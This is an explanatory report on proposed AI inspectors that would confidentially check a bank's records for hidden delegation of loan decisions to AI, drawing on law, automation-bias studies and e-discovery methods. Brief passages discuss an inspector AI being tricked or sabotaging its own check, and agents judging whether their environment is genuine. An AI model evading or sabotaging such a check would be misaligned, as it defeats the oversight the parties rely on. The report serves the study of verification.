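# Confidential AI inspectors that check rivals' internal records for hidden delegation to AI

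## What would a confidential AI inspector do, and why would rivals want one?

A confidential AI inspector is a proposed AI system that would read one organisation's internal records and tell a rival only whether the organisation had kept an agreed rule. Here, the rule is that people, not AI systems, make certain decisions. The inspected party is the organisation whose records the inspector reads, and the counterparty is the rival, which receives the answer but never sees the records. The answer, or verdict, might be as short as "compliant", "not compliant" or "unable to tell". The inspector reads decision records, meaning any stored trace of how a decision came about, such as emails, chat messages, tickets, approvals and system logs.

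Two hypothetical banks, Bank A and Bank B, compete for business customers, and each decides 100,000 applications for large business loans a year. They have agreed that a person must decide every application. If a proper decision takes a loan officer three hours, each bank needs 300,000 hours of work a year, or about 175 full-time staff. An AI system could decide the same applications in a small fraction of that time, so each bank has a constant incentive to let the AI choose and have an officer click "approve". This would be hidden delegation, in which an AI in effect makes a decision that the agreement reserves for a person, while the records name a person as the decider.

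Why would the banks sign such an agreement at all? Say that handing over the decisions saves a bank $20 million a year and costs its rival $30 million, through lost customers and through a share in the damage when similar AI systems misjudge the same borrowers. If both banks delegate, each ends up $10 million worse off than if both had held back. Yet whatever Bank B does, Bank A gains $20 million by delegating, and the same holds the other way round. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It does depend on the numbers: if the harm to the rival came to less than $20 million, both banks would do better with the AI and neither would want the rule. (Some people would want it for a wider reason, the gradual disempowerment argument that humans may lose influence through many small handovers to AI, but the banks need no such motive.)

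A promise alone won't work, because neither bank can see whether the other is keeping it. A loan that an officer weighed for three hours looks the same to the borrower and the rival bank as one that an AI approved in four seconds. This problem also affects which promises rivals make. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on AI agreements between the United States and China, argues that which rules get negotiated will depend largely on whether the parties can verify them.

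If Bank A opened its files to Bank B, Bank B could use the information in them about Bank A's prices, customers and methods of judging credit, whether or not Bank A had kept the rule. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models the same problem for an inventor with a secret worth ω to sell. Once she discloses any part of it, the buyer can take that part without paying. She therefore discloses nothing and keeps only α₀ω, the part of that value she can realise alone, and the buyer gets zero. Similarly, an honest bank has as much reason to refuse an open inspection as a dishonest one, so Bank B learns nothing from a refusal.

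Human inspectors sworn to secrecy would help, but they would still remember what they had read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with computer code, which designers can build to keep and transmit only what the job requires, and which every party can check byte by byte beforehand. This argument is strongest for short, ordinary programs. An inspector that can understand office email would be a large neural network. Two banks can confirm that they are looking at the same network, but they can't tell how it will behave by reading its billions of numbers.

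### One inspection, from contract to deletion

The most direct published description of such a system is in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought in April 2026. They call the idea confidential monitoring and verification, and intend it for any deal between firms or states that is currently too hard to monitor. Their outline is short, but the example of the two banks can fill in the details.

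Bank A and Bank B first sign a contract that jointly engages an AI auditor and specifies the questions it must answer. "Did a person decide every large business loan last year?" is too vague, so they would have to settle what counts as a large loan, what counts as deciding, and which answers the inspector may give. Bank A will also want to strike out any question whose answer would expose its pricing. As Harack notes of AI verification generally, an inspected party that knows the detailed content of a test can prepare for it and still defeat its purpose. The banks might therefore agree on the questions openly and leave the inspector's methods undisclosed.

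Bank A then gives the inspector access. In the sketch, the inspector reviews all of the inspected party's data, which for a bank includes the loan system, mail, chat channels, approval logs and the logs of its AI tools. Bank B gets none of this data. In simple versions, a third party that both banks trust would run the inspector. In more ambitious versions, the banks would trust the hardware and software instead, as in proposals for trusted capable model environments.

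Forethought suggests that the inspector could guide its reading with a "Bayesian knowledge graph". This is a map of competing hypotheses and the evidence for each, with probabilities that change as evidence comes in. One hypothesis might be that officers in a certain branch approve whatever the model recommends. The inspector would then look for evidence for or against it, instead of working through 100,000 files in order.

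The inspector would also ask for missing records as it worked. For example, if several loan files referred to a chat channel that Bank A had not handed over, the inspector would request it. Bank A could then supply the channel, explain that it no longer exists, or refuse.

That exchange feeds into the verdict, which in Forethought's design has two parts. The first gives the auditor's conclusions on the agreed questions. The second states how satisfied the auditor is that it had good access to the data and met no attempts to distort its conclusions. This second part lets Bank B distinguish "no violation found, and access was good" from "no violation found, but Bank A withheld a third of its messages". Otherwise, Bank A could get a clean result by withholding the incriminating channel. Both banks receive the same report. The design does not specify how long it should be, and each extra sentence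 of explanation could reveal something about Bank A's business.

The last step is to delete Bank A's data from the auditor's servers. Bank A would want better evidence of this than an assurance. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes work that uses trusted execution environments for one-time programs, which run exactly once and then verifiably delete their secrets. These environments are hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and attests which code is running. The paper also lists attacks that researchers have demonstrated on such hardware, some of which recover secrets from the timing of memory operations. Deletion also means that if Bank A later disputes the verdict, the inspector will no longer have its working copy of the evidence.

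### How hard the authors think it is

Forethought's sketch ranks six technologies roughly by how achievable it thinks they are with present tools, and puts confidential monitoring last. It says this "feels technologically difficult" because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. Its self-described low-confidence guesses at early uses include checking that documents withheld by a litigant really are legally privileged, showing investors that a firm is viable without handing over its detailed accounts, and showing that a supply chain is ethical without naming the suppliers. The first projects it suggests include a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and a way to demonstrate exactly which code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. Later possibilities include robot inspectors that visit offices and interview staff.

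The same sketch includes a closely related idea that it rates as easier, structured transparency for democratic oversight. Structured transparency is a framework for letting people use information only for an agreed purpose. Here an oversight body obtains a public institution's operational data, and AI systems compare it with the institution's public claims and flag mismatches. The sketch's example of what this might catch is the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. In the simple version, the AI only helps an existing watchdog read more, and people still review the most important findings. According to the sketch, decent reliability at that core task is possible today, and the tools could be tried on internal documents that have since come out from old cases, such as the Enron emails.

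The two systems would do much the same reading, but they differ in who receives the result and how hard the inspected party is likely to resist. A watchdog's staff can open a flagged file, but Bank B can't, so it has to rely far more on the inspector's report. A bank with $20 million a year at stake also has a reason to manipulate the data it deposits. According to the paper, the technical requirements rise substantially when an institution does this, perhaps with AI, and confidential monitoring has to meet those higher requirements.

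They also warn that confidential coordination tools could serve price-setting and other collusion against the public. This applies to banks too, since two lenders that agreed to keep a process slow and expensive, and then secretly policed each other, would have to explain the agreement to a competition authority.

### Clearing a violator, accusing a complier

An inspector can make two errors that matter to the banks. It can clear a bank that broke the rule, or accuse one that kept it. The detection rate is the probability that an inspection flags a party that has broken the rule, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a party that has kept it. A verdict of "unable to tell" is neither error, but an inspector that returned it every year would be of little use.

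Recall, which is easy to confuse with the detection rate, is the share of the items sought that a search finds. If Bank A let its AI decide 2,000 loans and the inspector identifies 500 of them, recall is 25 per cent, but the inspector has still caught Bank A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on this difference when it proposes a classifier to screen the queries people send to AI models in a data centre. The classifier may be able to miss many violating queries, because a useful violation would take many queries and finding even one would be serious.

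The arithmetic is simple if each hidden delegation has the same independent chance r of coming to light. With k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is only 1 per cent and there are 300 delegated loans, the chance of catching at least one is about 95 per cent. This optimistically assumes that the inspector's chances of catching each loan are independent. A bank that hides one loan well will probably hide the rest the same way, so the inspector may miss them all.

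The same calculation shows that an honest bank could easily be accused. If the inspector mistakes a human decision for a delegated one only once in 100,000 decisions, an extraordinarily low error rate, and one flag is enough for "not compliant", then Bank A, which makes 100,000 decisions a year, has about a 63 per cent chance of being accused each year even if it keeps the rule perfectly. The banks could require many flags before an adverse verdict, but then very low recall would no longer be enough. They could have someone double-check each flag, but that person would have to see the file, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that confirming flagged items without leaking sensitive information may be difficult. False alarms also weaken the inspector's deterrent effect, because a bank that expects to be accused whatever it does has less to lose by cheating.

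### What exists so far

Searches in October 2026 found no working inspector of this kind. One may still exist, since two firms running a private trial would have little reason to announce it. People have built or tested parts of one.

Harack describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each party inspected the code, which then ran on private data from more than one organisation without exposing either side's data to the other. He thinks the approach could work at scale now for commercial material of low to medium sensitivity, but he would not trust today's hardware to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. The method may therefore already be good enough to protect loan files, but rival defence ministries could hardly rely on it. The demonstration also concerned AI systems, and did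 not test whether office correspondence can show who really made a decision.

There are also language models that judge compliance from paperwork. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) surveys programs it calls Inspectors, which read an AI system's technical documentation or logs to assess whether it meets regulations. It finds that these programs have blind spots because they examine text and not the system's models or datasets, and it treats remote attestation of their inputs as an open problem. In the bank example, the problem would be proving that the files the inspector reads are really Bank A's.

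*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that organisations are not doing forbidden AI research. One proposal is close to the banks' inspector: an AI screens code, experiment logs and research documents and outputs only findings relevant to compliance. Scher names two difficulties. Outside parties must be able to verify that the right review happens every time it should, and the AI must be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the check itself. Scher also says that some of the 28 methods are not ready to implement.

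In the nearest experiment, described in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied AI agents negotiating the sale of an invention. Under the *NDAI Agreements* design, the agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment that deletes everything they said if they reach no deal. A seller's agent should then speak freely if it can tell that the environment is genuine. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players given this protection had formed fewer and weaker alliances than players without it, and the researchers suspected that the agents did not know when they were safe. So they tested ten models on ten inventions in a total of 2,000 runs, varied the evidence that the environment was secure, and had another model score how much each seller disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

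Average disclosure was 0.303 when the prompt described an unprotected setting and 0.445 when it merely claimed protection. Adding a passed hardware check raised the average only to 0.468, and the effect varied widely, with seven models disclosing more and three disclosing less, including GPT-4o, which dropped by 0.531. A failed check cut disclosure in all ten models, to an average of 0.091. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety. They simulated the check results and ran none of the tests in real secure hardware, and disclosure is an indirect measure of how a model judges its surroundings. For an inspector, the result matters less at the hardware level, where the banks can check the attestation themselves, than for the second half of Forethought's report, where the AI has to say whether its access was good and whether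 anyone tried to mislead it. That again requires the AI to verify that things are as they should be.

Theorists are also asking how much a counterparty could check without trusting the inspector. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an AI that drafts a fitness-for-work assessment from an employee's medical records. The employer wants to be sure that the records support the conclusion but must not see them. Formally, the AI claims that its output x passes a public test D, which may consult an outside resource f, so that D^f(x) = 1. A proof of this claim is zero-knowledge if it convinces the employer and reveals nothing about the hidden data beyond the claim itself. For the banks, x would be "compliant", the hidden data would be the loan records, and D would have to specify what counts as a person deciding a loan. Even then, Bank B would learn only that records supporting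 the verdict exist, and Bank A could have fabricated those records to pass the test.

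## What in the records would show that an AI, not a person, made the decision?

European data protection law already distinguishes between decisions that people make and decisions that machines make and people sign. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Because the article protects individuals, it wouldn't cover most of Bank A's loans to companies. But the two banks could use the same test in their contract, and regulators and courts have spent years working out how to apply it.

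Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a firm can't get round the word "solely" by having one employee click a button at the end of the process. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the authorities wrote that human involvement has to be meaningful and that a token review doesn't count.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave only a broad outline and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case thought this argument would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not because it didn't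 know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". So the court cared about how closely the outcome followed the score, and having an employee between the two made no difference. If the banks adopted the same principle, Bank A could not escape it by buying its recommendations from an outside company. The banks would need to set their own percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, because the ruling doesn't give one.

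In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that software flagged the cases and two members of its risk team then reviewed them, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. The court doubted that this review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". One reason, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, was that Uber gave no example or figure for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

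Accounts of the outcome differ. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won on their requests for information. Yet the WageIndicator summary also states that the deactivations were not solely automated. The ruling is therefore more useful as a guide to the evidence a court wants than as a clear precedent.

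According to WageIndicator, drivers in a parallel case against the ride-hailing firm Ola asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated rides. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including the assignment of rides, though nobody at either company would have thought of each assignment as a decision signed by an employee.

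In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French authority CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it had never automated permanent deactivations and would appeal. The original complaint dates from 2020, so two regulators with legal powers to demand evidence took six years to reach a finding that Uber still contests, while the banks would want an answer every year.

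### What counts as meaningful

British law now contains the phrase that the EU rules leave to guidelines. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what it takes this to mean in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should:

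- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

A reviewer should be involved in every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part, and an inspector could read that record. A review that takes place only after a customer complains doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls that kind of review human intervention.

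This guidance is still a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and does not expect the statutory code of practice to take effect until 2027. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A decision that fails the test would count as automated and so violate the banks' agreement, but UK law has let firms automate most significant decisions since February 2026 if they add safeguards.

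In *Meaningful human involvement*, its report on automated recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, software marked each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, although a green candidate in the same process could get a human decision from the same manager.

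An inspector can't classify a bank's whole lending process as human or automated from the procedures manual. It has to look at individual files, and at refusals separately from approvals. If it sampled only approved loans, an officer who reads every application the AI recommends and bulk-rejects the rest might look conscientious.

### Traces of a rubber stamp

Ordinary office software leaves several traces that bear on the ICO's criteria. Each has an innocent explanation as well.

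| Trace | What it can show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a file to approving it | The approval came too quickly for anyone to have read the file | The officer read it earlier, or on paper |
| Whether the officer opened the accounts and other source documents | The officer did not consult the evidence | A colleague presented the case at a meeting |
| Rate of overrides | How often officers depart from the AI's recommendation | The AI is usually right |
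| Edits to the AI's draft | The officer engaged with the text, or left it alone | The draft needed no changes |
| When the officer wrote the reasons | Reasons written after approval may only justify it | The officer thought first and typed later |
| The officer's power to refuse | Without this power, the officer can't be the decider | None, if the software or the rules block refusals |

Most of these traces are better at ruling out a human decision than at proving one. An officer can't read a loan file in four seconds, but a file left open for three hours doesn't show that the officer read it, since they may have been away from their desk. Edits are also weak evidence of a human decision, because an officer can change "shows strong growth" to "has grown strongly" without considering whether the company has grown.

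Total review time is more informative than the time spent on a single file. If Bank A needs about 175 loan officers but its payroll shows only 20, those officers have about 20 minutes per file even if they do nothing else all year. The inspector can then conclude, without opening any files, that officers did not properly review most of them. Bank A would also find it harder to fake 155 employees than to fake a timestamp.

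The best-known real case of very fast review is at the American health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the procedures that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches.

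Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. It also said the software was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI.

An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the patients' files. It is weaker evidence that a machine made the decisions, because people at Cigna had chosen which diagnoses justified which procedures. The ICO's draft guidance discusses a simpler case, in which a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and a system rejects the others. A person made that decision and the system only applied it. Bank A might similarly refuse every company less than two years old. Timestamps could not show whether that was one human decision or thousands of automated ones,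 so the banks would have to agree on how to count it.

Override records are just as ambiguous. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and should have the "authority and competence" to go against it. An officer who never overrides the AI might lack that authority, or the AI might be very good. To tell which, the inspector could check what happens to officers who do override it. Suppose Bank A requires a two-page justification for each override and none for an acceptance, and managers' emails complain about staff who "slow things down". Officers would formally have the authority to override the AI, but the extra work and their managers' disapproval would give them good reason not to.

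### Fourteen decisions in every hundred

An override rate is more useful with a baseline. Suppose officers at Bank A follow 99 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The bank also has some officers decide comparable files without seeing the recommendation, which the AI still produces and stores. These officers reach the same answer as the AI 85 per cent of the time.

Without the AI's advice, then, officers would have disagreed with it on 15 files in every 100, but with the advice they disagree on only one. The recommendation must therefore have changed the outcome of at least 14 files in every 100. The total could be as high as 16, because the advice may have turned officers against the AI's recommendation on the one file where they now disagree, and towards it on 15 others. Over a year, the recommendation changed the outcome of at least 14,000 of Bank A's loans.

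This calculation only works if the two sets of files are comparable, which in practice means assigning them at random. If the officers without recommendations got the difficult cases, their 85 per cent would be a poor guide to what the other officers would have done without recommendations. Chance also affects the result. With 1,000 files decided without the AI, the 85 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

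The 14 changed decisions measure the AI's influence, which is different from delegation. On the other 85 files, the officer and the AI would have agreed anyway, but the officer may still have clicked "approve" without reading anything, which would be hidden delegation. An officer who changed her mind on one of the 14 may have done what a careful person should. For example, the AI might have pointed out that the borrower's largest customer had just gone bankrupt, and she might have checked this and agreed.

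Two very different banks could therefore produce the same figures. At one, officers accept the recommendation without thinking on a share d of files, and decide the rest as they would have without it. Their agreement rate is

0.99 = d + 0.85(1 − d)

which gives d = 0.14 / 0.15, or about 93 per cent. At the other bank, officers read every file, and the AI's reasons win them over on 14 of the 15 files where they would have disagreed. They also end up at 99 per cent. The first bank has delegated nearly all its decisions, and the second arguably none.

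### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them got advice without deliberate mistakes, and half got advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. All the physicians had completed training in AI and had 75 minutes for the six cases, but those given the planted errors still scored an average of 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

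An earlier experiment found a larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

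Neither study had a group that worked without AI advice, which is the comparison the banks would need. Some of the physicians who got bad advice might have misdiagnosed those cases on their own. The studies also concern doctors, who may behave differently from loan officers with sales targets. And people don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

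So an inspector can't assume that officers who see an AI's recommendation will follow it blindly. But a bank could still fail a strict test even if its managers want people to decide and give them time and training, because many officers might defer to the AI anyway. The banks would have to decide whether their rule covers this or only intentional delegation.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to distinguish persuasion from deference is to give officers some recommendations that are wrong. For example, the AI might recommend a loan to a company whose accounts show six missed repayments. An officer should notice this unless they rely on the recommendation instead of reading the file. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener spots them.

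The banks would first give the same files to officers who don't see a recommendation, to find out how easy the planted errors are to spot. If these officers catch 90 per cent of them, the bank whose officers defer on 93 per cent of files would catch only about 6 per cent, while the bank whose officers read everything and change their minds only for good reasons would catch close to 90 per cent. Fifty planted files would be enough to show the difference, with about three caught at the first bank and 45 at the second, so the test would need only a tiny share of the year's loans.

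Most real results would fall somewhere in between. If officers without the recommendation catch a share c of the errors and officers with it catch a share s, a rough estimate of deference is

d = 1 − s/c

If officers at Bank A caught 45 per cent of the errors, for example, the estimate would be 50 per cent. This treats every missed error as a failure to think, but an AI that writes well might also persuade an attentive officer to approve a bad loan, and the formula would count her as deferring. The choice of errors also matters, because obvious mistakes make officers look more careful than they are, and the banks learn nothing from mistakes that nobody could find from the file.

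A test like this is also harder to carry out, because someone has to put false recommendations into a live lending system, whereas the inspector in Forethought's sketch reads records. Bank A would have to allow the test and stop any approved loan before money left the bank. Anyone who knew about the planted files could warn the officers, and staff who learned that tests always took place in March would read more carefully that month.

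An inspector that can only read records could look for accidents that work like planted errors. Suppose Bank A's AI had a fault for one week that made it misread accounts in foreign currencies. The inspector could check whether officers noticed the fault or approved the affected loans at the usual rate. It could also look at outages. If officers really spend three hours on each file, they should be able to carry on when the AI is unavailable, perhaps more slowly. If approvals stop completely and resume within minutes of the AI's return, it's hard to believe that people were making the decisions. The inspector can't schedule these accidents, though, and a bank with a reliable AI might have none worth studying.

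### When the AI only prepares the decision

All of this assumes that the AI makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Cases in which the AI recommends nothing are harder.

Bank A's AI could draft three loan offers and ask the officer to choose. She might think hard about the choice and reject the AI's first option half the time, which would give her a high override rate. But if the AI had left out the option of refusing the loan, or a cheaper offer that the borrower would have preferred, she would have had no chance to consider it. An inspector would need to see which options the AI discarded, but many systems may not store them.

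The AI could also influence outcomes by deciding which applications an officer sees first. Suppose it puts 30,000 of the 100,000 applications in a queue for full review and the other 70,000 in a queue that officers clear in batches. Every file in the first queue could meet the ICO's criteria, but those in the second would closely resemble the red candidates in the ICO's recruitment case. The AI's sorting would in effect have decided most of the applications before any officer opened one.

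Summaries are probably the hardest case. An officer might spend 40 minutes on a two-page summary of a 200-page file, write her own reasons and refuse the loan against everyone's expectations. The records would look like strong evidence that she made the decision. But if she read only the summary and the AI had omitted the missed repayments, her reasoning would rest on the AI's choice of facts. The ICO's criterion that reviewers consider the data behind a decision suggests that reading the summary alone wouldn't be enough. In its example of meaningful involvement, the recruiter reads the candidates' answers and has access to their CVs as well as the AI's ranking. A planted-error test can cover summaries if the tester removes an important fact from the summary, leaves it in the file, and counts how many officers find it.

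A serious objection to treating a summary as delegation is that senior people have always based decisions on papers that someone else prepared. A bank director who reads a junior analyst's memo still makes the decision, and arguably the same is true if an AI wrote the memo. Whether this objection holds depends on why the banks wanted the rule. If they wanted an accountable person behind each loan, the AI's memo may be no worse than the analyst's. But part of the harm in their agreement came from similar AI systems misjudging the same borrowers. Two AI systems that overlook the same warning sign could cause that harm through summaries just as easily as through recommendations, whereas a thousand human analysts would probably make more varied mistakes.

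### The definition has to come first

Suppose the officer with the two-page summary approved the loan. If the agreement says that "a named employee must approve every loan", Bank A has complied. If it copies the ICO's criteria, Bank A has probably broken it, because she never looked at the accounts. If it forbids any AI output that could change the outcome, Bank A has certainly broken it, but nearly every office that uses AI to search its files would break that rule too. Even an inspector that read the records perfectly would have no basis for choosing between these answers, and if the banks left the choice to it, an AI would be deciding what counts as a human decision.

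A workable definition would also tell the banks which records to create. They might agree, for example, that a person decides a loan only if an officer with authority to refuse it:

1. opens the application and the accounts
2. records a provisional answer, with reasons, before the system displays any recommendation or summary
3. makes the final decision after seeing the AI's work, and explains any change.

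If officers recorded a decision before seeing the AI's answer, each file would show whether they disagreed with it at first and whether they then switched to it. The inspector could count both without needing a separate group of officers for comparison. If officers switched in 14 of every 15 disagreements, the inspector could read their explanations to see whether they cited anything from the accounts. The AI could no longer narrow the evidence before an officer formed a view, but the order in which it ranked files could still determine which ones she reached.

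This would take up some of the time that AI summaries save the banks, and officers might enter a careless provisional answer to get to the recommendation. An officer could also ask a chatbot on her own phone before typing anything, which would leave no trace in the bank's systems. The ICO's criteria apply to every decision, but tired officers will approve some of the 100,000 loans a year without proper scrutiny. The banks would still have to set in the contract how many of those loans Bank A may have before the verdict becomes "not compliant".

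## How well can machines find and interpret evidence in a large body of internal records?

Once Bank A and Bank B have agreed on what counts as a person deciding a loan, the inspector has to find the relevant records and interpret them. Lawyers have long experience with this kind of search. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to comply. Since about 2010, many companies have used technology-assisted review, in which lawyers label some of the documents and software uses those labels to predict which of the others are relevant.

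Suppose a borrower sues Bank A and demands every message about the use of AI in lending. The bank holds a million messages. A typical review would go like this:

1. Lawyers read a few thousand messages and label each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. Software compares the wording of the two groups and scores every remaining message by how closely it resembles the relevant ones.
3. Lawyers read the highest-scoring messages and label those too, and the software recalculates the scores.
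4. They repeat this until new batches contain few relevant messages, then set the rest aside unread.
5. They draw a random sample from the unread pile, read it and count the relevant messages in it.

The last step is the elusion test, and the share of the unread pile that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. Say the lawyers read 200,000 messages and found 45,000 relevant ones, which leaves 800,000 unread. They sample 2,000 of those and find 20 relevant, an elusion rate of 1 per cent. The review has therefore missed about 8,000 messages, and its recall is

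45,000 / (45,000 + 8,000) ≈ 85 per cent

With a sample of this size, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so recall could be about 78 to 90 per cent.

The elusion rate can be misleading when relevant messages are rare. If only 500 of the million messages mattered and the lawyers found 100 of them, recall would be 20 per cent, but the 400 they missed would make up only 0.05 per cent of the unread pile. A sample of 2,000 messages from that pile would contain one missed message on average, and could easily contain none. An inspector looking for hidden delegation would probably face this problem, because the evidence may be a few dozen candid messages among years of routine mail.

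The test also relies on reviewers to recognise relevant messages in the sample, and reviewers often disagree about what is relevant. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), two teams labelled the same 5,000 documents from a real merger investigation. Both teams marked only about 28 per cent of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant.

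### What lawyers learned about searching

People are also bad at sensing how much they have missed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword searching on about 40,000 documents (350,000 pages) from a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers on the case wanted at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents for each request and believed they had them, but the searches found only about 20 per cent on average. Nearly 80 per cent of the documents returned were relevant, so the results gave the lawyers no sign that others were missing.

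Part of the trouble was that people described the same event in different words. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and the company's critics called it that in their letters. People who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation", so a search for "accident" missed what they wrote. Similarly, few loan officers would write "I let the AI decide", but some might write that they had "cleared the queue".

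From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the TREC Legal Track, an annual exercise in which research groups and companies searched the same collections and had their results scored. The collections included about seven million documents from tobacco lawsuits and, later, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In the track's interactive task, a senior lawyer for each topic made the final decision about which documents were relevant.

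*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) uses the 2009 results to compare software-assisted review with people reading every document. Over five topics, the software-assisted teams had average recall of 76.7 per cent, against 59.3 per cent for the manual reviewers. Their average precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, was 84.7 per cent, against 31.7 per cent for the manual reviewers. Staff on the software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9 per cent of the documents.

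These figures come from two of the strongest teams in the exercise, including Cormack's own at the University of Waterloo. The manual reviewers were law students and contract lawyers. The figures show that software-assisted review can beat people reading everything, but a careless team with the same software could do much worse.

American courts accepted the method soon afterwards. In *Da Silva Moore v Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails to search, Judge Andrew Peck approved a protocol that began with a random sample of 2,399 documents and ended with another of the same size, drawn from the discarded documents. The defendant also agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it had used to train the software and how it had labelled them. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v Vale*, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would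 let a party use technology-assisted review if it wanted to. He also warned against holding the method to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

The protocol from the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation, in which buyers accused American poultry producers of fixing prices, is more demanding. Grossman, the court-appointed special master, issued it in 2018. It calls for a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read because the software had ranked them too low. An expert then labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

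This catches mistakes by the human reviewers that an ordinary elusion test leaves out. Suppose the expert agrees with 450 of the 500 "relevant" labels at Bank A, finds 10 relevant documents among the 500 "irrelevant" ones, and finds 20 among the 2,000 unread ones. Scaled up to the full groups of 45,000, 155,000 and 800,000 messages, recall is

40,500 / (40,500 + 3,100 + 8,000) ≈ 78 per cent

instead of the 85 per cent from the simpler calculation. Under the protocol, recall of 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't settle the matter, because it also depends on what the missing documents contain.

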